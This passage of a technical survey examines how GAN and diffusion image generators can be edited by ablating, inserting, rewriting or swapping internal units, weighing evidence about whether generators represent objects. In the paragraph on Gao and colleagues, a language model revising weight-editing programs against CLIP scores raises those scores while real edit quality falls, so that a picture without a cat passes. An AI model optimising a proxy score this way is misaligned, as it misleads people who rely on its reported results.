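Random ablation made the FID worse by about six points in all three generators. In their settings, Tousi and colleagues specify 20 percent of a layer's units, or about 100, whereas Bau and colleagues zeroed 20, which probably explains much of the difference between their results. The two papers' FIDs aren't comparable, because they come from different numbers and selections of images. Tousi and colleagues also show a picture in which removing more units gradually shrinks a stain in the corner but degrades the trees and the church. Ablation is therefore specific for small sets of units and becomes less specific as the sets grow.

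The results also depend on how the units are chosen. Jeong, Han and Choi (2021), in *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, looked for units that have high values only in a small region around the latent vector, without using labels or another network. Suppressing 100 such units per layer improved a realism score for four StyleGAN2 generators and a Progressive GAN trained on faces, but lowered it for the Progressive GANs trained on bedrooms (from 1.017 to 1.002) and churches (from 1.012 to 1.000). Jeong and colleagues suggest that severe artifacts need a more sophisticated correction than simple ablation.

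These findings matter for the tree result because they show that small ablations can have narrow effects. They are not evidence that generators divide scenes into objects, since a network that only fitted textures together could also have a few units that produce stains.

### The walls behind the trees

When trees disappear from the church pictures, walls and windows appear in their place. Bau and colleagues conclude that the generator had computed more detail than the final picture needed, and that zeroing the tree units revealed this detail. They write that this "strongly suggests" a structured model of the scene that goes beyond the visible pixels. *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (2022) repeats a version of this interpretation, in which the generator may still produce objects that other objects then cover.

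There is a simpler explanation. About ten layers run after the ablation in layer4, and they combine information from neighbouring positions. Training has adjusted them to produce complete churches. If they receive strong signs of a wall on both sides of a gap and no sign of a tree in it, they might well continue the wall across the gap, with windows at the usual spacing. In that case, the wall behind the tree didn't exist in any form until the ablation.

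Filling in of this kind can work. *Amodal Completion via Progressive Mixed Context Diffusion* (Xu, Zhang and Shi, 2023) recovers the hidden parts of objects in photographs with a pretrained diffusion model that fills masked regions from their surroundings. A photograph doesn't record what is hidden, so the model has to invent something that fits. A church GAN isn't trained for this task, as such models are, but its later layers also have to make neighbouring regions fit together. Filling in isn't always reliable, though. In *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding* (2023), Stable Diffusion filled masked regions in ways that were consistent with depth and support between objects, but it sometimes failed on occlusion, where one object hides part of another.

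*PandA* (Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence from GANs that bears on both explanations. Its method uses no labels and decomposes a generator's activations into regions and "appearance" vectors, each a mixture of all the units in a layer. In all five generators they studied (three versions of StyleGAN, a Progressive GAN and BigGAN), the researchers frequently found one vector that corresponded to background. Adding this vector to the activations at an object's location replaced the object with a background that suited the image.

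Because the vector is the same for every image, it can't contain the details of any one background. Those details must come from the rest of the activations. The source could be the object's own position, which would support Bau and colleagues, or the positions around it, which would support filling in. Oldfield and colleagues add to the activations without erasing what was there, so their edits don't rule out either source. They also mention that removing a tree doesn't remove a shadow that it cast elsewhere. The shadow evidently has its own values at that layer, and the later layers don't correct it once the tree has gone, so their ability to make a picture consistent is limited, at least over a distance.

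Some generators are designed to represent what is behind an object. GANformer2, the model in *Compositional Transformers for Scene Generation* (2021), builds a layout by placing segments on top of each other, for example a road first and then a car. Removing the car reveals the road that the model had already placed there. A Progressive GAN doesn't layer segments in this way, so we can't infer from its design that it represents a wall hidden behind an object.

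Reading the wall from layer4's activations wouldn't distinguish the two explanations either. The picture after ablation is $f(\mathbf{0}, \mathbf{r}_{\text{rest}})$, so under both explanations the other activations determine what appears behind the tree. The explanations differ on whether that information is at the tree's positions or in the surroundings. One could test this with two pictures that have a tree in the same place, where ablation reveals a window in one and plain brick in the other. The experimenter would swap the values of the 492 other units between the pictures at the tree's positions, leave the surroundings unchanged, and then zero the tree units. If the window moves to the other picture, the generator had encoded it behind the tree, but if each wall still continues its own surroundings, the later layers filled the gap.

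Bau and colleagues didn't report a test like this, and the closest measurements come from other kinds of model. In *Zero-Shot Novel Depth Synthesis Using 3D Foundation Models Scene Representations*, Akola and Fouhey (2026) looked for representations of hidden surfaces in VGGT and WorldMirror, two networks that estimate a scene's three-dimensional shape from photographs. They trained a linear probe to predict, for each pixel, the distance to the first visible surface and to those behind it. The relative error was 0.197 for VGGT and 0.167 for WorldMirror, compared with 0.319 for always predicting the dataset average. Such a probe could be adapted to a GAN, but the average is an easy baseline. A floor usually continues behind a chair, so a probe with information about only the visible surfaces would beat the average too.

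*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) proposes a stricter test of whether a generator's activations contain information that its output lacks. A diffusion model estimates the finished sample at each denoising step, and the paper recommends training the same kind of probe on that estimate as on the activations. In models that generate human movement, the activations gave more information early on, but the advantage was small and short-lived. A similar test for the church GAN would try to predict what ablation reveals, first from layer4 at the tree's position and then from the finished picture with the tree still in it. Only the difference in accuracy would count as hidden detail.

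The most careful test of hidden objects comes from video. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) uses pairs of scenes that differ only inside a hidden region, so a correct prediction can't come from the visible surroundings. It tests V-JEPA 2, which predicts missing parts of a video as internal representations rather than pixels. In one version of the model, a probe's estimate of the probability that a hidden object was present fell from 0.92 in the first time step after the object disappeared to 0.00 in the second. Each time step lasted 0.27 seconds. Video models of this type score above chance on intuitive physics tests that involve occlusion, so plausible behaviour around hidden objects doesn't imply that a model keeps track of them.

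For now, filling in seems the safer explanation of the church walls. It requires only what the later layers already do, and what is behind a tree never reaches the discriminator, so training doesn't directly reward the generator for computing it. A mixture of the two explanations is also quite possible. The grid in layer4 is so coarse that a position at the edge of a tree often covers some wall as well. The activations there have to represent both, whether or not the generator models what lies behind the tree. Under either explanation, removing the tree signal leaves the building signals usable, which is what the claim of selectivity requires.

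### Objects that only shrink

A photograph of a church doesn't need to include trees, but other objects are harder to remove. Bau and colleagues used the search to find 20 units for each of five classes in a conference-room generator and measured the share of pixels that disappeared over 1,000 images. Most of the people, curtains and windows vanished. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared completely.

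How easily an object can be removed depends on the scene as much as on the object. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but in a bedroom generator they were about as hard to remove as the conference-room tables and chairs. Across generators for five types of scene, ablation sometimes made windows smaller or fewer, and sometimes replaced them with similar objects, such as paintings.

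Bau and colleagues suggest that the difficulty depends on how far the generator has learned that an object is optional. They say chairs define a conference room, so the generator has not learned to leave them out. They add that modern building codes require windows in bedrooms, and that the GAN seems to have learned this pattern. A generator needs a variable for whether chairs are present only if some of its training photographs have none. If all of them have chairs, the later layers can draw chairs whenever the other activations indicate a conference room, and no small set of units will switch them off.

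This is plausible, but zeroing 20 units for every class could produce the same pattern. If all 65 of the living-room generator's sofa units help to draw sofas, zeroing 20 leaves 45, and the sofas might only shrink. Classes that appear in nearly every photograph, in many styles and positions, may well have more units than classes that appear occasionally. Chairs would then be harder to remove because 20 is a smaller share of their units, even if the generator has learned to draw conference rooms without them. This kind of redundancy does occur, since the kitchen generator often drew large windows without unit 314.

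The list of 20 can also miss the right units. The search starts from IoU scores, which depend on the segmentation model, and gradient descent may stop at a set that is good but not the best. Tousi and colleagues found that several units in one layer of a church generator together caused a texture defect. Neither of two automatic rankings included all of these units in its top 20, and zeroing either top 20 left the defect in place. Zeroing 15 units that the researchers picked by hand removed it. Someone who had seen only the first two attempts might have concluded that the generator could not avoid the defect.

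When a window turns into a painting, that also suggests that a window is a combination of several variables, some of which it shares with other objects. The 20 units probably separate windows from paintings, while other units still indicate a framed rectangle on the wall. The search selects units by how many window pixels they remove, so swapping a window for a painting counts as a complete success.

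Removing successively larger sets of units would help to decide between the explanations. If the generator represents chairs redundantly, they should eventually vanish and leave an empty but recognisable conference room, whereas if it has not learned that chairs are optional, they should persist until the room becomes unrecognisable. The second outcome would be hard to interpret, because Tousi and colleagues observed that large ablations damage the image, which might make the room unrecognisable for unrelated reasons. Counting how many training photographs lack each class would allow a cleaner test. Bau and colleagues' explanation predicts that the classes most often absent will be the easiest to remove, even when the experimenter zeroes the same fraction of each class's units instead of the same number.

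## Adding doors to generated churches

Bau and colleagues tried adding doors to pictures from a Progressive GAN trained on churches, because removing objects doesn't show that a generator can recombine parts. The doors appeared in some places and not in others, which is also their main evidence that a generator's output follows relations between objects.

### Forcing 20 units at one position

An insertion overwrites only 20 of the 32,768 numbers in layer4, the values of 20 door units at a single position.

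The two main papers choose the units and their new values differently. In *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau and colleagues chose units by searching for a large average causal effect. They set each unit to its mean value at positions where the generator draws doors, weighted by how fully a door covers each position. In 2020, Bau and colleagues chose units by IoU and set each one to its threshold $t_u$, the level that only 1 percent of its values exceed.

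The 2018 value is typical of a door by construction, but the 2020 value may be lower or higher than is typical. If doors cover 0.5 percent of positions and a unit has its highest values exactly there, the top 1 percent of its values includes all the door positions and an equal number of others, so $t_u$ is lower than the unit's value at any door. If the unit also has high values at windows, which are much more common, $t_u$ could be higher than its usual value at a door.

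The choice of value matters most where no door appears. If the value is too low, a door may be missing only because the signal was weak. If it is too high, the later layers may receive activations outside their normal range, and their response may be poor evidence of how they usually work. Both versions of the experiment gave the same broad pattern, so that pattern probably doesn't depend on the exact value. Raising the value step by step at one position in the sky would test this more directly.

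### Where the doors appear

*GAN Dissection* shows doors inserted into five buildings. Each new door's orientation, size, material and style suit the building. On their project page, Bau and colleagues describe a heavy door facing left added to a big stone wall and a small curtain door facing right added to a little hut.

The 20 inserted values are the same every time, so the differences between the doors must come from the activations that the experimenter left unchanged. The inserted values evidently encode something closer to "door here" than to the pixels of a particular door.

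In most positions, however, no door appears. In 2018, Bau and colleagues grouped their attempts by the class of object at the chosen position. Doors could be added to buildings, particularly where there was a window or brick, but not to trees or sky. *On the Units of GANs*, a short account of the same work by Bau, Zhu and colleagues, describes a position that already has a window as particularly good.

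Bau and colleagues ran a more systematic experiment in 2020, trying the insertion at every position of the 8×8 grid in 10,000 random images, for a total of 640,000 insertions. They used a segmentation model to count the new door pixels after each one. Doors were easy to add to buildings, especially on top of an existing window, and nearly impossible to add to trees or sky.

The segmentation model used for these counts is unreliable on pictures unlike real photographs, so it might miss a door in the sky even if the generator drew one. Missed doors probably aren't the main explanation for the counts, because in the published example of an insertion on a tree, a human viewer can't see a new door either.

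The second reason is that the effect of sky could partly be an effect of height, since church doors are usually near the ground and the sky is at the top of the picture. Comparing buildings with trees in the same row of the grid would separate the two effects, and the 640,000 insertions should include plenty of such cases.

### Following the change through later layers

To see what happens to a door signal that produces no door, Bau and colleagues inserted the 20 units at a sample of positions and measured how much every later layer changed. Units differ in their usual range, so the researchers divided each unit's change by its mean magnitude. For a layer with $d$ units, the measure is roughly

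$$\Delta = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{u=1}^{d} \frac{\text{mean}\,|r'_u - r_u|}{\text{mean}\,|r_u|},$$

where $r_u$ is a unit's activation in the original picture and $r'_u$ is its activation after the insertion. A change of 0.5 in a unit with a mean magnitude of 2 counts as 0.25.

The normalised change grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer12. At layer14, the last layer before the one that produces the colours, the change was larger when the insertion was near a building than near trees or sky.

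The growth alone is weak evidence of a special mechanism for doors. The insertion changes 20 units at one position, and each later layer spreads that change to other units and neighbouring positions, so some growth would be likely whatever the 20 units encoded. The peak also falls among layers where one would expect a door to turn into visible detail, because those layers mostly match materials, edges and colours, at least in the living-room generator.

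The contrast between places is more informative, although not at layer14, which is so close to the pixels that a larger change there is nearly equivalent to a visible door. The contrast is useful for finding the layer at which successful and unsuccessful insertions begin to differ. Bau and colleagues plotted the two groups separately for this purpose, but their written conclusions cover only the overall growth and the contrast at the end.

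### Do later layers "veto" a misplaced door?

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues conclude that later layers can "veto" a door that doesn't suit its context. Their 2020 paper describes a learned computational structure that prevents the generator from drawing a door in the sky or in a tree. Both descriptions suggest that the later layers detect an unsuitable place and cancel the door. The experiments fit that account but also fit two weaker ones.

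The first alternative is that a door needs support from its surroundings. Let $d$, $w$ and $s$ be signals for door, wall and sky, each either 0 or 1, and consider two units that a later layer might contain:

$$\text{support: } \max(0,\ d + w - 1), \qquad \text{veto: } \max(0,\ d - s).$$

On a wall, with $d = 1$, $w = 1$ and $s = 0$, both units give 1 and a door appears. In the sky, with $d = 1$, $w = 0$ and $s = 1$, both give 0. The two units therefore produce identical pictures, but only the second contains anything like a rule against doors in the sky. The first gives 0 there because it has too little input.

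The two would differ at a position with neither wall nor sky, where the support unit gives 0 and the veto unit gives 1. An experimenter could try to create such a position by zeroing the sky units in a region and then inserting a door there. The layer-by-layer measurements could also help distinguish them, because a vetoed signal might spread through a few layers before something cancels it, whereas an unsupported one would never grow much.

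Training gives some reason to expect the support version. The later layers learned from whatever values the earlier layers produced. They often received door values where there was also a wall, and learned to turn those values into doors. If the earlier layers rarely produced strong door values in the middle of a sky, the later layers had little opportunity to learn to cancel them.

A detail of the 2018 method suggests that whether a door appears at a position depends on the surroundings as well as the position itself. The search for door units skipped positions where no door would appear even with all 512 units set to their typical door values. These apparently included most of the sky. Overwriting every unit at a position in the sky removes anything there that encoded sky, so if no door appears, neighbouring positions must be preventing it. This is only a hint, because Bau and colleagues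 mention skipping these positions as a way of choosing useful examples, not as a measured result.

The second alternative, weaker still, is that the 20 units might only modify features the building already has, for example by darkening an opening, extending it to the ground or strengthening its frame. That would explain why windows are the best places for new doors, and why the style always fits. In one of the published examples, the insertion only enlarges an existing door. The windows that turned into paintings after ablation suggest something similar.

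Doors on brick count against this account, because a plain wall has no opening to enlarge. But each position in layer4 covers a large block of pixels, and a block that is mostly brick can still include the edge of a window. A stricter test would use only positions where neither the block nor its neighbours contain a window or a door. If doors still often appeared there, the units would be adding objects rather than only adjusting existing ones.

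Even then, the generator might depend on brick texture or vertical edges rather than on buildings as objects. A free-standing garden wall would be a useful test, because it has the texture of a building but is not one. The results so far support a learned dependence between door units and their surroundings, but it is less clear whether that dependence is a relation between objects.

Bau and colleagues ended *GAN Dissection* by asking why a door cannot be inserted in the sky and how the later layers suppress the signal. In his doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, Bau (2021) later proposed that a generator's layers work as a memory that associates patterns of concepts in one layer with patterns in the next. On this view, the missing doors reflect which associations the layers have stored, and changing those associations should change what the generator draws.

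### Painting with units

Bau and colleagues combined insertion and ablation in a simple painting program called GANPaint. Each button, such as "door" or "brick", corresponds to 20 units. Drawing on the picture activates those units at the positions under the brush, and erasing sets them to zero. The user chooses only the object and the place, and the generator fills in the pixels. In one example from the 2020 paper, a user paints a dome onto a church and the generator replaces the steeple with it. According to the project page, the program doesn't always do what the user wants, because the effect of a stroke depends on its context.

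The first version worked only on pictures that the generator had made itself. Bau, Strobelt and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior*, which first appeared at a computer graphics conference in 2019, extended it to real photographs. Their method has three steps. It first searches for layer4 activations $\mathbf{r}$ from which the generator produces something close to the photograph. It then edits them:

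$$\mathbf{r}_e = (1 - \mathbf{m}_c) \odot \mathbf{r} + \mathbf{m}_c \odot (s\,\mathbf{p}_c).$$

Here $\mathbf{m}_c$ is 1 for the units of class $c$ at the painted positions and 0 elsewhere, $\mathbf{p}_c$ holds the units' average values for that class, and $s$ is the strength. Setting $s = 0$ ablates the units, and setting $s = 1$ is essentially the insertion from 2018. Users can choose a low, medium or high strength.

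The third step is necessary because the generator usually gets the details of a real photograph wrong. The method leaves the early layers alone and multiplies the outputs of later layers by $1 + \delta_i$, where a small network learns the corrections $\delta_i$ for that one photograph. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the photograph and $f'$ is the corrected later part of the generator, the training minimises

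$$\big\lVert (f'(\mathbf{r}_e) - \mathbf{x}) \odot (1 - \text{mask}) \big\rVert_1 + \lambda \sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert^2 .$$

The mask covers the region the user painted, so the first term requires a match with the photograph everywhere else. The second term keeps the corrections small. Each edit takes a little under 30 seconds on one graphics processor.

Bau and colleagues asked 206 online workers to compare this method with others on 20 edited images. The generator without corrections was favoured in 37.4 percent of the judgments. Laplacian pyramid blending, a traditional way of merging two images, came closest to this method, with 47.2 percent. These ratings measure how well a new object blends into a photograph, so they are evidence for the third step and not for the object units.

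The researchers edited new photographs of churches that were not in the training set. Some included cars and lampposts, which the generator doesn't draw, but the church units still changed the parts of the building that it could represent. This makes it less likely that the units depend on some peculiarity of the generator's own pictures. The extension is modest, though, because the search looks for activations that the earlier layers could have produced. The units act on the generator's approximation of the photograph, so an object missing from that approximation can't be edited.

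In the photo editor, Bau and colleagues took the values for $\mathbf{p}_c$ from a reference picture instead of using averages, and the edited object took on some of the appearance of its counterpart in that picture. The units of a class therefore encode some of an object's appearance as well as its presence. How much they encode varies. Trees changed more than domes or skies, and a dome's shape could change but its colour could not. Dome colour presumably depends on other units or on the surrounding building, as the style of the inserted doors must.

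Bau and colleagues acknowledge that adding or removing one object can alter unrelated ones, which is evidence that edits aren't fully selective. Removal can also be incomplete. When a user tried to remove all the chairs from a room, distorted pieces resembling chair legs remained. The chairs seem to have broken into parts rather than become smaller, a difference that average pixel counts, like those for the conference-room chairs, can't show.

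## Changing what a generator draws in place of one object

Ablation and insertion change a generator's activations while it makes a picture, without changing its weights. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) changed the weights to give the generator a new rule that it follows in every later picture. One of their edited generators draws trees on top of church towers where the original would have drawn domes.

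### A layer as a memory

The method treats a layer as a memory that maps keys to values. A key $k$ is the list of numbers that one position receives from the previous layer. The value $v$ is the pattern that the layer produces from that key at the same position and its neighbours. In Bau and colleagues' example, a key has 512 numbers and a value has 256 numbers at each of 3×3 positions, or 2,304 numbers. The weights form a matrix $W$ with 2,304 rows and 512 columns, and $v = Wk$.

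This only redescribes what the layer computes, and it would fit any linear layer. It becomes informative if keys correspond to contexts, such as the top of a tower, and values to things to draw there. Bau and colleagues show that one key matches similar places in many different pictures, and that a value often draws a recognisable shape even when all other positions are set to zero. To find suitable layers, they compared patches drawn in isolation with patches cropped from whole pictures. The most suitable were layers 6 to 11 of StyleGAN2 and layers from 4 onwards in a Progressive GAN.

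### The smallest change that stores a new rule

Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that the layer receives and the columns of $V$ the values that belong to them. The derivation assumes that the trained weights $W_0$ are the best least-squares fit between the two:

$$W_0 = \arg\min_W \lVert V - WK \rVert^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W_0 KK^T = VK^T .$$

Now suppose that the key $k_*$ (tower top) should produce a new value $v_*$ (treetop). The new weights $W_1$ should store this pair exactly and otherwise fit the old pairs as well as possible:

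$$W_1 = \arg\min_W \lVert V - WK \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W_1 k_* = v_* .$$

The constraint adds a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$, with one number for each row of $W$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $W_1 KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$. With $C = KK^T$, which records how strongly the numbers in the keys vary together, and $W_0 C$ in place of $VK^T$, this becomes

$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda d^T, \qquad d = C^{-1}k_*, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W_0 k_*}{d^T k_*} .$$

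The last expression comes from substituting $W_1$ into the constraint. The change $\Lambda d^T$ has rank one because each of its rows is a multiple of $d^T$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $(d^T k)\Lambda$, so a context keeps its old value if and only if $d^T k = 0$.

An invented example with two numbers per key and per value shows why $C$ matters. Let a wall have the key $(1, 0)$ and a tower top the key $(1, 1)$, since a tower top is also part of a building. The two numbers in a value stand for dome and foliage. The old weights give $(0, 0)$ for a wall and $(1, 0)$, a dome, for a tower top. If walls occur three times and tower tops once, then

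$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d = C^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

To draw foliage on towers, set $v_* = (0, 1)$. Then $d^T k_* = 1$ and $\Lambda = (0, 1) - (1, 0) = (-1, 1)$, so

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

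The tower top now gives $(0, 1)$ and the wall still gives $(0, 0)$. Using $k_*$ itself as the direction would also have given the right output for the tower top, but it would have changed the wall to $(-0.5, 0.5)$, adding some foliage. The better direction can still change the output for keys outside the stored pairs. For example, a gable with the key $(1, 0.5)$ would go from half a dome to half a tree.

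Real layers include nonlinear steps, so Bau and colleagues keep the direction $d$ and find $\Lambda$ by gradient descent. To make an edit, a user copies an object from one generated picture, which supplies the value, and pastes it into another, which supplies the key. The user then marks a few similar places in other pictures, and these places determine $d$. An edit can also use several directions at once.

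### Spires and trees in place of domes

The main test used a StyleGAN2 trained on churches. Bau and colleagues edited its seventh convolutional layer to replace domes with spires or trees, and generated 10,000 images for each edit. A segmentation model counted the dome pixels that changed to the intended class. LPIPS, a learned metric of visual difference that is 0 for identical images, measured changes outside the domes. Online workers compared the realism of images from the rewritten generator and each alternative, making 1,000 comparisons per alternative.

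| | Domes to spires: pixels changed | LPIPS elsewhere | Judged more realistic than rewriting | Domes to trees: pixels changed | LPIPS elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 92.0% | 0.02 | – | 48.7% | 0.03 |
| Same layer, any direction | 80.7% | 0.29 | 38.1% | 41.3% | 0.45 |
| Retraining all weights | 41.2% | 0.36 | 27.1% | 10.2% | 0.31 |
| Copying pixels between aligned images | 70.0% | 0.08 | 8.9% | 46.4% | 0.09 |
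| Unedited generator | – | – | 63.8% | – | – |

The most informative comparison is with the second row, where the edit changes the same layer towards the same goal without restricting the direction of the change. Its side effects are more than ten times as large, so the selectivity comes from the direction $d$ and not just from editing a single layer.

The 92 percent figure is a little high, because the segmentation model has to label a spire as "building", so a dome that turned into a plain roof would count too. The tree figure doesn't have this problem. Raters preferred the unedited churches to those with new spires, so the edit made the images somewhat worse. Nobody rated the trees for realism, since they were meant to look fantastical.

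A third edit, which added open-mouthed smiles to faces, is weaker evidence. It raised the share of smiling faces only from 78.4 to 84.4 percent. Copying a mouth from one picture to another raised the share to 94.8 percent, but changed the rest of the picture far more.

Rewriting also removed watermarks better than ablation did. The church generator sometimes draws watermarks like those on stock photographs, and in 1,000 unedited images Bau and colleagues counted 64 in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Zeroing the 30 units most related to text left 6 at the bottom, and zeroing 60 left 4 and distorted the churches. A rank-one edit left none. The direction $d$ can mix all the units of a layer, so this generator probably encodes watermarks partly as a mixture of units.

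### Pairings that the training photographs lack

Bau and colleagues edited a horse generator by pasting a rider's helmet onto one horse and marking the heads of four others. The edited generator put hats on horses of various shapes and poses. The researchers say that the training photographs contain no horses in hats and that the original generator never draws any. The evidence is twelve pictures, the best matches to the marked context among 1,000, so it shows that the edit can generalise but not how often it does.

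When an edit makes a generator draw a hat on a horse or a tree on a tower, it joins the context of one object to the appearance of another, a combination the generator was never trained to produce. To that extent, what is at a location and what to draw there must be separable at the edited layer. Ablation and insertion can't easily show this, because removing a tree or adding a door still leaves a familiar kind of picture.

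Another edit, a change of rank ten, removes trees that stand in front of buildings, but the generator can still draw trees beside the buildings. However, an edit that removed glasses from faces sometimes left the distortion that the lenses had caused.

Trees grew on towers, but doors wouldn't appear in the sky. One likely reason is that the door insertion set 20 units at one position, whereas rewriting supplies a whole pattern of values for a patch, which leaves the later layers with much less conflicting information. Trees against sky and trees against masonry are also both common in photographs of churches, so a generator that only fitted neighbouring textures together might produce treetops on towers too. The hats are harder to explain in this way, although riders' helmets do appear close to horses' heads.

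Bau and colleagues also changed a relation between two objects. In a Progressive GAN trained on kitchens, adding windows to a wall makes shiny tabletops brighter. They generated 15 kitchens with and without windows and marked where the reflected light differed. They then looked for a rank-one change that would swap bright and dim reflections. In the published pictures, adding windows to the edited kitchens makes the tables darker, but the windows and tables still look normal.

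The relation can therefore change while the objects it connects stay the same. Bau and colleagues describe the relation as a rule that approximates how light travels, but a simpler signal that there is a window somewhere would be enough, if it reached the positions of the tabletop. They didn't count how many kitchens the edit affects.

### Changing one association in a diffusion model

In text-to-image models, the closest equivalent is to change what a word makes the model draw. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduced a method called TIME, which can make "roses" produce blue roses. It edits the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4, through which the prompt influences the image. Each of these 16 layers has two matrices that transform the embedding $c$ of each word, a list of numbers that represents the word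 in its prompt. For each matrix $W$, TIME minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert W' c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W' - W \rVert^2,$$

where $v_i^*$ is the output that the old matrix gives for the same word in "a pack of blue roses", and $\lambda$ limits the change. For a single word, the solution is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wc)\,c^T}{\lambda + c^T c} .$$

This is again a rank-one change, but its direction is $c$, without the correction by $C^{-1}$. Words with similar embeddings should also change, as with the wall in the example, and they do. Orgad and colleagues tested 104 edits, such as turning dogs green, on related prompts ("a puppy") and on neighbouring prompts whose images should stay the same ("a cat", "a wolf"). The edits worked in 88.1 percent of images from the edited prompts and 69.0 percent of images from related prompts. The neighbours kept their usual appearance in 68.3 percent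 of images, compared with 90.1 percent before the edits.

More recent work suggests much of this damage is avoidable. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?*, repeated 24 of the edits in the same model with newly written prompts. Neighbours kept their appearance in 71.7 percent of images with TIME and 73.0 percent with UCE, a similar method. Giving UCE a list of prompts to protect raised this to 86.8 percent. With or without the list, UCE was much weaker than TIME at making the intended change.

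These figures come from CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text. The test checks only whether a cat looks more like "a cat" than "a green cat", so a cat that changed in some other way could still pass. Gao and colleagues show that such scores can mislead. They had a language model, GPT-6 Astra, write programs that construct the weight changes, then revise the programs based on their scores. The revision raised the CLIP score on new scenes by 6.2 points, but the share of images that both contained the subject and matched the description, as judged by a vision-language model, fell by 9.7 points. In one edit meant to produce a green cat, a picture without a cat passed the CLIP test.

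The programs did better before revision, succeeding in 37.7 percent of images by the stricter measure, compared with 27.7 percent for a hand-written method that protected the same prompts. Each program kept the change from affecting a chosen set of text embeddings by requiring $d^T k = 0$ for every embedding $k$ in the set. Gao and colleagues call the gain over the hand-written method exploratory, and their preregistered pipeline showed no advantage.

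### Whether a successful edit locates the old rule

Editing layer 7 so that the generator draws trees on towers instead of domes shows that this layer can hold the new rule. The original rule for drawing domes might be stored in another layer or spread over several, with the edit overriding it.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found evidence for this kind of overriding in GPT-J, a language model. To estimate where the model carries each of 652 facts, such as the country a city is in, they added noise to the subject's name, copied the original activations back into a few layers at a time, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. They then replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, a rank-one edit that also treats a layer as a memory.

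If edits work best where a fact is stored, edit success should correlate with the fact's estimated location. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits, the correlation was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the estimated location raised this only to 94.8 percent. ROME worked well at nearly every layer tested. The paper's proposed explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do".

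Hase and colleagues list the GAN rewriting work among the studies that their result may affect. The kitchen edit seems especially likely to be affected, because Bau and colleagues chose layer 6 by trying the edit at each layer and keeping the one with the lowest error. This test identifies the best layer to edit, which is not necessarily the layer that held the rule.

Tests on image generators give mixed results. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, used the same noise-and-restore method on Stable Diffusion. In its text encoder, which turns the prompt into embeddings, only the first self-attention layer could restore the image. Editing that layer changed styles, objects and facts, but editing any of the other 11 did not. Unlike in GPT-J, the restoration results predicted where an edit would work.

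In the denoising network, the same method showed information spread over many layers, with little of it in cross-attention, yet that is where TIME makes its successful edits. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because restoring one cross-attention layer leaves the other 15 with the noisy prompt, whereas TIME edits all 16 together.

A different method did find a few important cross-attention layers. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) gave a small group of adjacent layers a different prompt from the rest, for example "a dog" instead of "Snoopy". Changing the prompt in two layers was enough to change objects in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the larger SD-XL needed five of 70. Edits to those layers worked in both models. The method also found controlling layers in a third model, DeepFloyd, but editing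 them failed. The researchers attribute this to DeepFloyd's text encoder, which spreads information over words that their edit does not change.

Random controls test the objection more directly. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) erases concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 by adjusting the weights of selected units, with an average success rate of 96.8 percent over six concepts. Adjusting random units still had a success rate of 67.1 or 74.5 percent, depending on how the researchers matched the sets for size. In *OrthoEraser* (2026), by contrast, suppressing the activations of a random set only reduced detections of the unwanted content from 646 to 598.

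The two studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the contrast between them makes sense. Adjusting weights almost anywhere in a model can create a new way to produce the desired output, whereas suppression has to disrupt something the model already uses. Ablation with a random control is therefore better evidence of where an object variable is located than a successful rewrite is.

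## Exchanging parts and layers between generated images

An experimenter who forces door units to a chosen value may pick one that the generator rarely produces at that place. Copying values from a second generated picture partly avoids this problem, because the generator has computed both sets of values and only their combination is new. If the result is a coherent picture with recognisable things from both sources, this is evidence that the generator can recombine parts. The evidence is weaker if the later layers turn almost any mixture into an ordinary picture.

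### Hybrids of two pictures

Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, generated two pictures from independent latent vectors, $\mathbf{z}_1$ and $\mathbf{z}_2$. At one layer, they took the values of some units $U$ from the computation of the second picture and the values of all other units from the first. They then ran the remaining layers on the combination. In the notation used for ablation, the hybrid picture is

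$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{hybrid}} = f\big(\mathbf{r}_{U}(\mathbf{z}_2),\ \mathbf{r}_{\overline{U}}(\mathbf{z}_1)\big).$$

The exchange covers the whole feature map of each chosen unit, so the experimenter chooses which units to exchange but not a place in the picture. To see where a set of units has its effect, Besserve and colleagues average over many pairs of latent vectors:

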